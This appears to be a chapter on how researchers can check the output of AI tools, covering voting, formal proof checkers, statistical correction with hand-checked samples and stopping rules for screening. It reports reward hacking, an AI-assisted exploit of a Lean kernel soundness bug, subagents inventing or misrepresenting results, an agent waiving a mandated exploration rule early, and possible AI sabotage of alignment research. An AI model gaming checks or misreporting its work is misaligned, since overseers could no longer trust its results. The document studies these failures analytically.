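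Brainstorming tolerates errors well. If a tool lists 20 possible reasons why a supplement might reduce anxiety, the researcher can discard a poor one in under a minute, and a poor one that she keeps will probably fail when she tests it. A claim that somebody has already studied an idea is harder to check, because that takes a proper search.

In a literature search, a researcher can quickly discard irrelevant papers, but she can find missing ones only by searching again, which is the work she hoped to avoid. If she replaces her database search with an AI tool, she cannot estimate the harm from missed papers. If she uses the tool alongside that search, it can only add papers, and discarding 60 irrelevant ones at half a minute each takes half an hour.

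A tool's usefulness for data extraction depends on how it presents its answers. For a typical meta-analysis in ecology with 230 values, the rates that Lagisz and colleagues measured imply about 24 discrepancies from Elicit and 4 from a second person. Suppose that extracting a value by hand takes four minutes, and comparing the tool's value with a quoted passage takes one. Extracting every value by hand would take 920 minutes, while checking the tool's values would take 230. If the researcher catches 20 of the 24 errors and extracts those values again by hand, that adds 80 minutes. She saves about ten hours in total, and the four remaining errors are as many as a careful person would make.

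If she catches only 12, eight extra errors remain. She still saves 642 minutes, so the tool is worth using only if each extra error does less harm than losing about 80 minutes of work. A wrong dose that changes the pooled result could easily do more harm than that. If the tool gives no quotations, she has to go through the paper again for each check. Checking alone then takes 920 minutes, and the tool saves no time.

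### How errors compound

In many research tasks, each step uses the result of the one before. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being right, and one mistake spoils the result, the chain has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of success. For 1,000 steps, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

The position of the checks matters as much as their quality. Suppose the researcher applies a perfect check only to the final result and starts again whenever the result fails. She needs an average of 2.7 complete runs for the 100-step task and about 23,000 for the 1,000-step one. If she applies the same check after every step and repeats only the steps that fail, she needs an average of about 101 steps in total for the shorter task and 1,010 for the longer one.

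An imperfect check between steps also helps a great deal. If it catches nine errors in ten, the error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%.

Such a check worked in an experiment with AI agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had an agent run whole research projects and delegate parts of the work to subagents. Five times, a subagent invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent had instructions to double-check the subagents' work, and it caught all five before they reached the final draft.

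The arithmetic makes most research look less reliable than it is, because many mistakes don't affect the result. A misspelled author's name in step 3 will not change the pooled effect in step 90. But a wrong inclusion rule in step 3 affects everything after it, so checks are most valuable early in the chain and at steps that many others depend on.

### Voting and shared errors

A tool can also repeat a step and take the majority answer, as in von Neumann's design. Suppose three answers to a yes-or-no question each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong when two or three of them fail:

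3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

Now suppose that in 5% of cases something defeats all three at once, such as a misleading abstract, while each answer is still wrong 10% of the time overall. In the other 95% of cases, each answer fails independently with probability 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.3%. The majority is then wrong with probability

0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.053² × 0.947 + 0.053³) ≈ 0.058, or 5.8%.

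More voters do not solve this problem, because they remove only the independent errors.

| Answers | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, 5% shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

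Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how correlated errors affect voting, using 174,384 votes from 28 models on four checking tasks, such as judging whether evidence supports a claim and whether a program is correct. They estimated the correlation between voters' errors on a scale where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the voters fail on the same items. The median correlation was 1.00 between repeated votes by one model, and a vote of three brought almost no improvement. The median was about 0.6 between openly available models from different families.

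Li and Hai also derive a limit on what voting can achieve. If every voter is right with probability p and the correlation is ρ, the error of an infinitely large majority is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) ÷ √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.6, this gives about 4.9%. Even an unlimited number of such models would only halve the error of a single one. The formula assumes equally good voters with one common source of error, so it is a rough guide for a real mixture of models.

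Other tests also found little benefit. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three AI judges scored 89.61%, and the best single judge scored 89.55%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the majority vote did not always select it. The paper attributes this to shared errors, since models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Another likely cause is that weaker models outvoted the best one.

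Voting works better when the wrong answers differ from one another. If a trial used 600 mg and the wrong answers are split among 60, 300 and 1,200 mg, the right dose can win with less than half of the votes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) makes this point but also reports that models often concentrate on a single wrong answer. It found correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between repeated answers from one model. By its formula, N answers with correlation ρ are equivalent to N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent answers. Ten answers with a correlation of 0.53 are therefore equivalent to about 1.7 independent answers, and adding more would never bring the total to two.

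A majority vote is also not always the best rule. When missing a relevant paper does more harm than reading an irrelevant one, the researcher can keep any paper that at least one of three models votes to include. Li and Hai found that setting the threshold according to the harm each kind of error does, and allowing for correlation, reduced losses by about 16% compared with a simple majority. Most of the reduction came from taking the harm into account.

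The same problem affects AI checkers. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models, and this method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grading model. A wrong answer counted as right whenever both models had made the same mistake. A check that uses different evidence is less likely to share the tool's errors. If a model extracted a dose from a trial's abstract, rereading the abstract adds little, but checking the trial's dosing table could expose an error.

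### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Leading models at the time could solve the puzzle with five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

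The team's system, MAKER, gave each move to a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. The prompt contained the strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting positions, and both went into the next prompt. Because each call started fresh, a long history of earlier work could not cause errors.

For each step, the software collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. If an answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

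1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ).

If one answer in 1,000 were wrong, the system would make about 1,000 mistakes over the whole puzzle without voting. Requiring a two-vote lead would give it about a 35% chance of making no mistakes, and requiring a three-vote lead would raise that to about 99.9%. Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 1,000 times less likely, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes.

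The software also discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong. Discarding the flagged answers mainly reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Some of these shared errors remained, and one step took 18 rounds of voting, but the finished solution had no mistakes.

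Li and Hai found that repeated votes by one model were nearly useless, yet here they worked almost perfectly. The type of error probably explains the difference. In an early test, Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 steps, and no step failed both times. The model could apply the rule but made occasional errors, which voting removes. A model that judges whether evidence supports a claim can misinterpret the evidence, and voting doesn't remove that error because the model will repeat it on the next attempt.

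Few research tasks divide into steps as cleanly as this puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues gave the model a strategy to carry out, and they acknowledge that their method does not yet cover finding one. Each position on the pegs also contains all the information needed for the next move, whereas deciding whether a trial belongs in a review can depend on the research question, the other trials and a definition that the team settled months ago. It is also easy to check whether two moves match, but two summaries of a trial can differ in wording and both be right.

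Data extraction is the common research task most like the puzzle, because each value is short and usually comes from one paper. But some extraction errors are misconceptions, as when Elicit confused ethics approval with a registered protocol, and these would probably recur across ten votes. The team points out that an ordinary program would solve the puzzle faster and without errors. Averaging a column of doses is also better done with code, for the same reasons.

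### A cheap and dependable checker

Unreliable tools are best suited to problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. A tool can fail thousands of times with little harm, because the check rejects the failures.

In July 2026 an AI model helped to settle the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939 (Gao, 2026, *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*). The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one point into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space around each point. If this determinant is a nonzero constant, the map is reversible near every point. According to the conjecture, the map must then be reversible as a whole.

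The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's Claude Fable with work leading to the map. It sends the point (x, y, z) to a point with these three coordinates:

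(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

Terence Tao explains how to check the counterexample in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog *What's new*. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). It therefore has no inverse, so the conjecture is false. Anyone can confirm where the three points go with school arithmetic, and computer algebra confirms the determinant almost at once.

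Finding the map was much harder. For a typical polynomial map of this degree, the determinant has more than 1,000 coefficients that would all have to vanish, so Tao considers it highly unlikely that a brute-force search would have found one. (The post puts the number at 1,299, but its formula gives 1,329, a slip with no effect on the counterexample.)

Mathematicians could accept the result without knowing how the model had reached it, because the check had settled whether the conjecture was true. Van den Essen, who had worked on the problem since 1985, writes in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that it was "not at all clear" how Alpöge had found the example, apart from the use of AI. Van den Essen wanted to understand the result and worked out an elementary route to it without AI.

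Epoch AI notes that most open problems require a proof of a general statement, not an object that a computer can test. Proof assistants extend automatic checking to these problems. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a person or an AI writes both the statement and the proof in a precise formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules. A proof's length doesn't make the check less reliable, because the kernel checks each of 10,000 steps as strictly as the first.

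### Proving the wrong statement

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If the formal version accidentally allows zero, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a solution, and the software will certify a "disproof" of a true theorem.

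Errors that make a statement too easy to prove are harder to notice. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) starts from a standard theorem that a continuous function on a certain kind of set has a highest point. In the correct formal version, some point x is at least as high as every point y. If the translator swaps the order of "some x" and "every y", the statement becomes that for every y there is some x at least as high, which is trivially true because x can be y itself. Lean will accept a short, valid proof of this version, and someone could cite it as if it established the theorem.

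AI reviewers can miss errors in how a result is stated. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a project that formalised part of statistical learning theory, in which three wrongly stated results survived several rounds of checking by the AI. The agent could not complete the proofs and kept proposing larger rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples showing that the statements were false. The paper recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and that a statement be rechecked if attempts to prove it repeatedly fail.

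Formal proof therefore leaves people with much less to check. They can carefully read a one-line statement instead of following a 100-page argument, but checking the statement still requires expertise. For its benchmark of open problems, Epoch AI had a mathematician review each statement its own software had translated, and then used a proof checker to verify the proofs. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a stricter workflow that locks each statement and requires approval from two reviewers other than its author before anyone writes a proof.

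Dependable checkers are scarcer outside mathematics. Ordinary code can run a program and measure its speed, and a laboratory can test whether a predicted compound works. But Ding and colleagues classed nine of the systems they examined as running a full research loop on their own, and only one of these, which predates language-model agents, had an externally validated check inside the loop. They also cite the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, who found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated the agent's work.

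### Work that is hard to judge

In an essay on automating AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, Carlsmith examines what happens without a dependable check. The essay distinguishes work that improves a measurable score from ordinary empirical science and from conceptual research, such as an argument about how a future system would behave. A score takes seconds to read, and experiments can test a scientific claim. People check conceptual work mainly by thinking about it, which Carlsmith considers a comparatively weak method.

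Checking such work may take as much effort as doing it, because a reader may have to think through the whole problem to find the flaw. The expected harm is also uncertain. Evaluators may be unable to tell what to think of an output at all, which Carlsmith calls "cluelessness".

Carlsmith argues that people's ability to judge their colleagues' conceptual work does not show that they can judge the same work by an AI, because they rarely judge a colleague's output alone. They also have evidence about the process, such as reason to believe that the colleague is honestly trying to get the answer right, and this evidence is harder to get for an AI system. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is any good, which suggests that direct judgement is not very reliable even for human work.

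Kirgis and colleagues tested how far checks can improve open-ended research. They gave the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers to agents using Claude Opus 4.8, one question per agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to additional computing power. The papers' original authors graded the results as conference submissions. Both rejected the agent's paper, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

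The agents did all of the engineering without help, and the graders found their first hypotheses reasonable. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or hand-picked datasets and dropped them too soon. One agent tried several ways of detecting a change in a model's input data, failed, and concluded that no detector of that kind could work, which the human reviewer called "proof by example".

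AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults. Over about 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but never started again with a better design. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewers. The agents failed to recover from the faults the reviewers had detected because the reviews mixed serious flaws with minor complaints, without indicating which ones required a new approach.

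Another safeguard failed. Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to explore for at least 48 hours before writing, but a subagent could waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. One agent stopped exploring after five hours. A minimum exploration time offers little protection against a model's poor judgement if the same model can waive it.

It is also unclear how good the AI reviewers were. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The reviewers' usual verdict was "weak reject", which was milder than the experts' and may have encouraged small repairs.

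This evidence is open to several objections. The experiment covered only two papers, and the graders had already chosen their own methods and knew that an AI had written the submissions. The core team also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that rapid, self-sustaining AI progress is imminent. However, they published the reviews and logs so that others can check their interpretation, and a rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

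Newer models may do better, since the team could not test the strongest model then available. But the later models that Epoch AI tried on its own work in autumn 2026 also fell short of its standards for employees. More fundamentally, much useful research may not be open-ended. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in which agents beat human baselines on automatically scored tasks, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. They accept that progress in AI may depend more on such tasks than on the open-ended work they tested.

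### Errors shaped to pass the check

The errors discussed so far were accidental, but a tool can also produce errors that pass a check because they fit the check's weaknesses. Retrying until an answer passes is enough to cause this. Suppose a check accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. If the tool is right 90% of the time, about 99% of the accepted answers are right. If the problem is so hard that only 1% of attempts are right, a tool that retries until something passes will give a right answer only about 9% of the time, because the same check is applied to far more wrong answers.

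Training can make this worse. If developers reward a model whenever its answer passes, they also reward the wrong answers that pass, and the model will produce more of them. If the check now accepts half of the wrong answers, only 2% of the accepted answers to the hard problem are right. Carlsmith lists this kind of cheating, called reward hacking, alongside cluelessness as a way evaluation can fail. The two problems make each other worse, since people will not notice the weaknesses of a check they cannot evaluate.

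Even proof checkers can accept invalid proofs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of whole numbers. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar had produced it with AI assistance, and it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. A security notice from Openwall (2026) reports that a second checker, Nanoda, had also accepted it.

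According to the release notes in Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference*, a single proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and a separate bug in Nanoda. If two checkers each miss one bad proof in 1,000 by accident, and independently, both will miss about one in a million. That calculation does not apply to a proof designed to get past both. Adding a different checker still makes cheating harder, but by much less than the calculation implies.

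Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, expects more such cases, and Openwall quotes the warning that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* records a bet on the subject, in which one bettor argues that training models to satisfy a proof checker will teach them to cheat it. The argument is plausible, but a deliberately published exploit does not show that ordinary training has already had this effect.

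The Collatz case also shows why a formal checker is worth having. Within three days, Kiran Gopinathan had reduced the false proof to a minimal example, and the developers released a fix an hour after the report. Anyone can now recheck old proofs with the corrected version. If a model has learned to write reports that persuade human graders, there is no comparable fix, because nobody can correct the graders' judgement and reapply it to every report they have approved.

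Not every agent cheats when it has the chance. Kirgis and colleagues searched the logs and code of their two main runs and found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them and reported negative results. Their papers failed because of poor judgement, which detecting cheating would not fix.

A researcher can protect herself by using a check that the tool has had no chance to adapt to. If an agent has revised its report until an AI reviewer approves, that approval is weak evidence that the report is correct, and she learns more by recalculating one key result from the raw data. Developers can do the same by keeping some tests out of training and using them only to measure the finished system.

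Carlsmith proposes that developers first automate the parts of alignment research that experiments or formal methods can check, then use the automated researchers to test and improve methods for judging conceptual work. One test would be to plant known flaws in arguments and measure how many a new reviewing method finds. Carlsmith thinks this approach has a real chance of success but warns that it may take too long if AI capabilities advance quickly. It is also less secure if the AI systems deliberately sabotage their research, because they would be helping to design the checks meant to catch them.

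## How can hand checks on a sample correct for the rest?

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of 10,000 abstracts on herbal supplements report a benefit. An AI tool can label every abstract in an afternoon, but she doesn't have time to check them all. If she reads a random sample herself, she can measure the AI's average error and subtract it from the result for the whole set. This can make the overall share accurate even though it doesn't correct the individual labels.

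### Correcting an average

This method is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average as

mean AI label over all items + mean of (human label − AI label) over the checked sample.

The AI marks 30% of the 10,000 abstracts positive. The researcher reads a random sample of 500. The AI marks 31% of the sample positive, and she marks 25%. The AI's false positives make up 8% of the sample and its false negatives 2%, so it overstates the sample's positive share by 6 points. The corrected estimate for all 10,000 abstracts is 30% + (25% − 31%) = 24%.

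The standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary from sample to sample, is

√(variance of the differences ÷ n + variance of the AI labels ÷ N),

where n is the number of checked items and N the number with AI labels. The difference is −1 for 8% of the sample, +1 for 2% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964. The variance of the AI labels is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The standard error is therefore √(0.0964 ÷ 500 + 0.21 ÷ 10,000), or about 1.5 points.

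| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels alone | 30% | 0.5 points | 29.1% to 30.9% |
| 500 human labels alone | 25% | 1.9 points | 21.2% to 28.8% |
| Corrected estimate | 24% | 1.5 points | 21.1% to 26.9% |

The estimate from the AI labels alone looks the most precise but is about six points too high. Having the AI label another 90,000 abstracts would narrow the interval without correcting that error. To match the precision of the corrected estimate without the AI, the researcher would have to read about 880 abstracts instead of 500.

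Survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name "difference estimator". Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the approach to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, without assuming anything about how the AI works.

Poor AI labels can make this estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone. If the AI had 10% false positives and 10% false negatives, the standard error would be 2.0 points, compared with 1.9 using the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by weighting the AI labels, with the weight calculated from the checked sample. A weight of 0 ignores the AI, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. In the main example, the best weight is about 0.68 and lowers the standard error to 1.3 points. With the poorer AI, the best weight lowers it from 2.0 to 1.7.

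*PPI++* says its intervals always improve on those from human labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds only for large samples, because the weight given to the AI labels is estimated from the same human labels. For data that follow a bell curve, the method helps only if the correlation between AI and human labels exceeds 1 ÷ √(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. The threshold is 0.24 with 20 human labels but only 0.04 with 500, so the problem mainly affects very small samples.

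### Errors that differ between groups

Researchers often compare groups, for example to find out whether company-funded trials report benefits more often than other trials. If the AI overcounts benefits by six points in both groups, the estimated difference between them is still correct. If it overcounts only in company-funded trials, perhaps because their abstracts are more upbeat, it adds a false difference between the groups.

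Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient records to test whether a new antibiotic raises the risk of a side effect. The true effect was 1.0 on the logistic regression scale.

| Simulated labeller | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Makes errors at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses more side effects in patients on the new drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
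| Misses more side effects in the other patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

Both of the more accurate labellers gave worse estimates than the least accurate one.

Yang and Wang then repeated two published studies with labels from eight AI models. In a trial of a literacy programme, the effect was 0.44 when people scored the children's essays and from 0.19 to 0.35 when the AI models did. The other study had found that Russian state television credited officials with good economic news more often than it linked them to bad news. Labels from two of the eight models gave the opposite result. The original labels came from crowd workers and may also be wrong, but the models' results conflict, so at least some of them must be wrong.

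A much larger test suggests that such changes are common. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 13 million labels from 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses, comparing each conclusion with the one from human labels. The average rate of wrong conclusions was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant effect in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none, and missed 32% of the effects found with human labels.

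Some of these reversals are minor, since a result can cross the threshold for significance when its p-value moves from 0.06 to 0.04. Errors were most frequent near that threshold, but they remained common far from it. The models are also old now, and newer ones may do better. Still, a researcher could exploit the variation in results. By trying different models and prompts, Baumann and colleagues could produce a false significant effect for 94% of the hypotheses where no true effect existed.

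### Correcting a comparison

Design-based supervised learning applies the correction to each item, so that researchers can use the results in a regression. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, define the corrected label as

predicted label + (R ÷ π) × (human label − predicted label).

R is 1 if a person checked the item and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the item would enter the checked sample. With 500 checks among 10,000 abstracts, π is 0.05, so each checked abstract stands for 20. For simplicity, suppose the predicted label is the AI's label. If the AI marked a checked abstract positive and the researcher disagrees, the corrected label is 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19. This makes no sense as a label for one abstract, but the average of the corrected labels over all 10,000 is again 24%. If most of the errors are in company-funded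 trials, most of the correction applies to those trials too.

In the full method, a second model produces the predicted label. It is trained on the checked documents to predict the human label from the AI's label and other facts about the document. Egami and colleagues split the data into five parts so that no document's human label is used to train the model that predicts it.

In one simulation, AI labels that were 90% accurate gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. The correction was also tested on real data, with 100 human labels per dataset. For the share of texts containing misinformation, the AI alone was off by 9 percentage points, and its interval almost never contained the true value. The corrected interval contained it 96% of the time, and the typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. For toxic language,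 where the AI was right only 57% of the time, the corrected intervals were still valid, but the typical error was 4.9 points, barely below the 5.0 for human labels alone.

### Choosing which items to check

A random sample includes many items that the AI almost certainly labelled correctly. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) introduced a way to check uncertain items more often and still get valid results. The researcher gives every item some chance of being checked and weights each check by the inverse of that chance. A checked abstract that had a 20% chance counts five times, and one that had a 1% chance counts 100 times.

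In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) used the model's stated confidence to set each text's chance of being checked by hand. As human labels came in, they updated their estimate of how often the model was wrong at each level of confidence and adjusted the chances. They used the method to estimate five quantities, such as the share of news articles that lean left. For the same precision, it needed at least 25% fewer human labels than human labelling alone.

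It also beat a method that checked items at random, but that method gave the AI labels full weight, so some of the gain may come from better weighting. Without correction, one of the five estimates pointed in the wrong direction, and this was on the task where the AI and human labels agreed most.

Choosing items by the model's uncertainty can backfire if the model is confidently wrong. If the researcher finds an error in an abstract that had a 1% chance of selection, that one check moves the estimate for 10,000 abstracts by one percentage point. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) found that poor uncertainty scores made this approach less precise than random checking in a test on election survey data. They propose mixing the two, with more random checking when the scores predict error poorly. All three approaches gave valid intervals in that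 test, so the poor scores reduced precision but did not bias the result.

### What the correction requires

The researcher must randomly choose which abstracts to check, giving every abstract a known, nonzero chance of being chosen. She can't just check the first 500 in a list, or the 500 with free full text, because the AI may make different errors on the rest. She also can't use the checked abstracts to improve her prompt, because the correction would then be too small.

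The human labels used as the reference must be accurate, because their errors carry over into the result. If the researcher overlooks one in ten of the abstracts that report a benefit, and makes no other mistakes, the true share is about 27%, not 24%. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes a correction that combines at least three imperfect labellers and needs no perfect reference. Classic methods of this kind assume that the labellers' errors are independent, which is doubtful for language models.

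Stopping as soon as the result looks good also invalidates ordinary confidence intervals. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers intervals that stay valid whenever the researcher stops. If she uses ordinary intervals, she should fix the number of checks in advance. In the abstract example, a standard error of 1 point would take about 1,220 checks with the original method, or 1,875 human labels without the AI. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning such studies.

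Baumann and colleagues question whether the correction is worth using. With 100 human labels, the confidence-based method reduced the false positive rate to the intended 5%. But the corrections they tested raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points, compared with an uncorrected mixture of human and AI labels. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels led to fewer wrong conclusions on average than any method that included AI labels.

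Correction misses more effects partly because uncorrected labels give intervals that are too narrow, which turn up more real effects as well as more false ones. A stronger objection is that correction does poorly compared with using human labels alone, though the quality of the AI labels probably explains some of this. When the unchecked set is very large, the best weighting reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between AI and human labels. A correlation of 0.76, as in the abstract example, cuts it by 58%, but a correlation of 0.3 cuts it by only 9%. A small pilot can therefore show whether the AI labels are worth including.

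### Checking the papers a tool rejects

A corrected total is not enough for a systematic review, because the reviewers need the relevant papers themselves. Papers that the tool wrongly rejects go unnoticed unless someone checks a sample of the rejected papers.

Suppose the tool rejects 10,000 papers, and the researcher reads 300 of them at random and finds none relevant. The "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* attributes to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, gives 3 ÷ n as the upper end of a 95% confidence interval when a sample of n contains no cases. Here that is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%, so up to about 100 of the rejected papers could be relevant. The rule works because, if 1% were relevant, the chance that all 300 sampled papers would be irrelevant is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

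The harm depends on how many relevant papers the tool kept. If it kept 400, recall could be as low as 400 ÷ 500, or 80%. If it kept 40, recall could be as low as 40 ÷ 140, or about 29%.

*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) used a sample to estimate how many papers its review had wrongly excluded. A second reader checked 122 of the 591 rejected papers, sampled from every exclusion category, and found seven that belonged in the review. Weighted by category size, the rate of wrong exclusions was 4.5%, which implies about 21 more among the papers that weren't reread. Estimated recall was still 98.6% because the review already had 1,522 papers. In a review with 30 papers, missing another 21 would put recall at 59%.

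Sampling can also show where to look for missed papers. For *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), reviewers sampled 150 of the 2,343 papers an AI had rejected, sampling the medium-confidence rejections at a higher rate. They flagged 9 of the 60 medium-confidence papers in the sample for another look, and the audit eventually added 12 papers to the review. They accepted the high-confidence rejections after sampling 90 of them. Even if none of those 90 was relevant, the rule of three means that up to about 3% of all the high-confidence rejections could still be relevant.

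Random samples are inefficient when relevant papers are rare. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a similar problem in a set of postings, where 13% had the feature of interest and the AI missed 55% of those. A random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 misses, and the precision of the corrected estimate would depend on them.

### When to stop screening

In another common design, software ranks papers by predicted relevance, and people read from the top, stopping before the end. They need a rule for when to stop, because they don't know how many relevant papers remain.

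A popular rule is to stop screening after a fixed number of irrelevant papers in a row. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2024) cites an evaluation of stopping after 50 such papers. Recall at the 5th percentile was as low as 53%, and the most common saving in work was zero.

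Another rule estimates the total number of relevant papers from an initial sample. *When to stop reviewing* gives the example of 5 relevant papers in a random 100, which suggests 500 in a set of 10,000. But a 95% interval around that estimate runs from about 160 to 1,130. Reviewers stop too early if the estimate is too low and read everything if it is too high.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, propose a stopping rule with a statistical guarantee. The reviewers choose a target, such as 95% recall with 95% confidence. At some point they stop following the ranking and read the remaining papers in random order. After each paper, software calculates the probability of finding so few relevant papers if recall were still below the target. When that probability falls below 5%, the reviewers can stop reading.

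Suppose reviewers have found 400 relevant papers and 10,000 remain unread. Recall is below 95% only if at least 22 relevant papers remain, because 400 ÷ 422 is 94.8%. If 22 remained, the chance of finding none in about 1,270 random draws would be 5%. The reviewers can therefore stop after about 1,270 draws if every paper drawn is irrelevant, leaving more than 8,700 unread. If they find one relevant paper, they need about 1,900 draws in total.

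The guarantee requires a lot of checking in small reviews. If a review has found 40 relevant papers, missing three would put recall below 95%, and ruling that out would take about 6,300 draws. On test datasets the rule saved 17% of the work on average, much less than the savings often quoted for ranking software, but those figures usually come from finished reviews, where the ideal stopping point is already known. The guarantee also covers only the papers that the search returned, and holds only if readers recognise the relevant ones.

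The "target method", which *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) attributes to Cormack and Grossman, offers a similar guarantee. Reviewers first draw papers at random until they have ten relevant ones, then screen the papers in ranked order until they have found all ten again. If the ranked screening had found less than 70% of the relevant papers, the chance that it had found all ten would be below 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. By the same arithmetic, 95% recall would require 59 randomly drawn relevant papers.

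Many published reviews give readers no way to judge the risk. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* found 96 evidence syntheses in which software had excluded papers automatically, and 57 of them did not state a stopping rule.

Some researchers object that recall is the wrong target, because one large trial can settle a question that ten small ones would barely affect. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) proposes stopping when the evidence is sufficient for the decision at hand. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) also takes into account the costs to the person making that decision. These rules could save a lot of reading when the answer is clear early. But the unread papers may differ from the read ones. If the software ranks trials with positive results first, the estimated effect of a supplement could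 look stable long before anyone reaches the trials that found no effect.

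## Can researchers tell when to trust the output?

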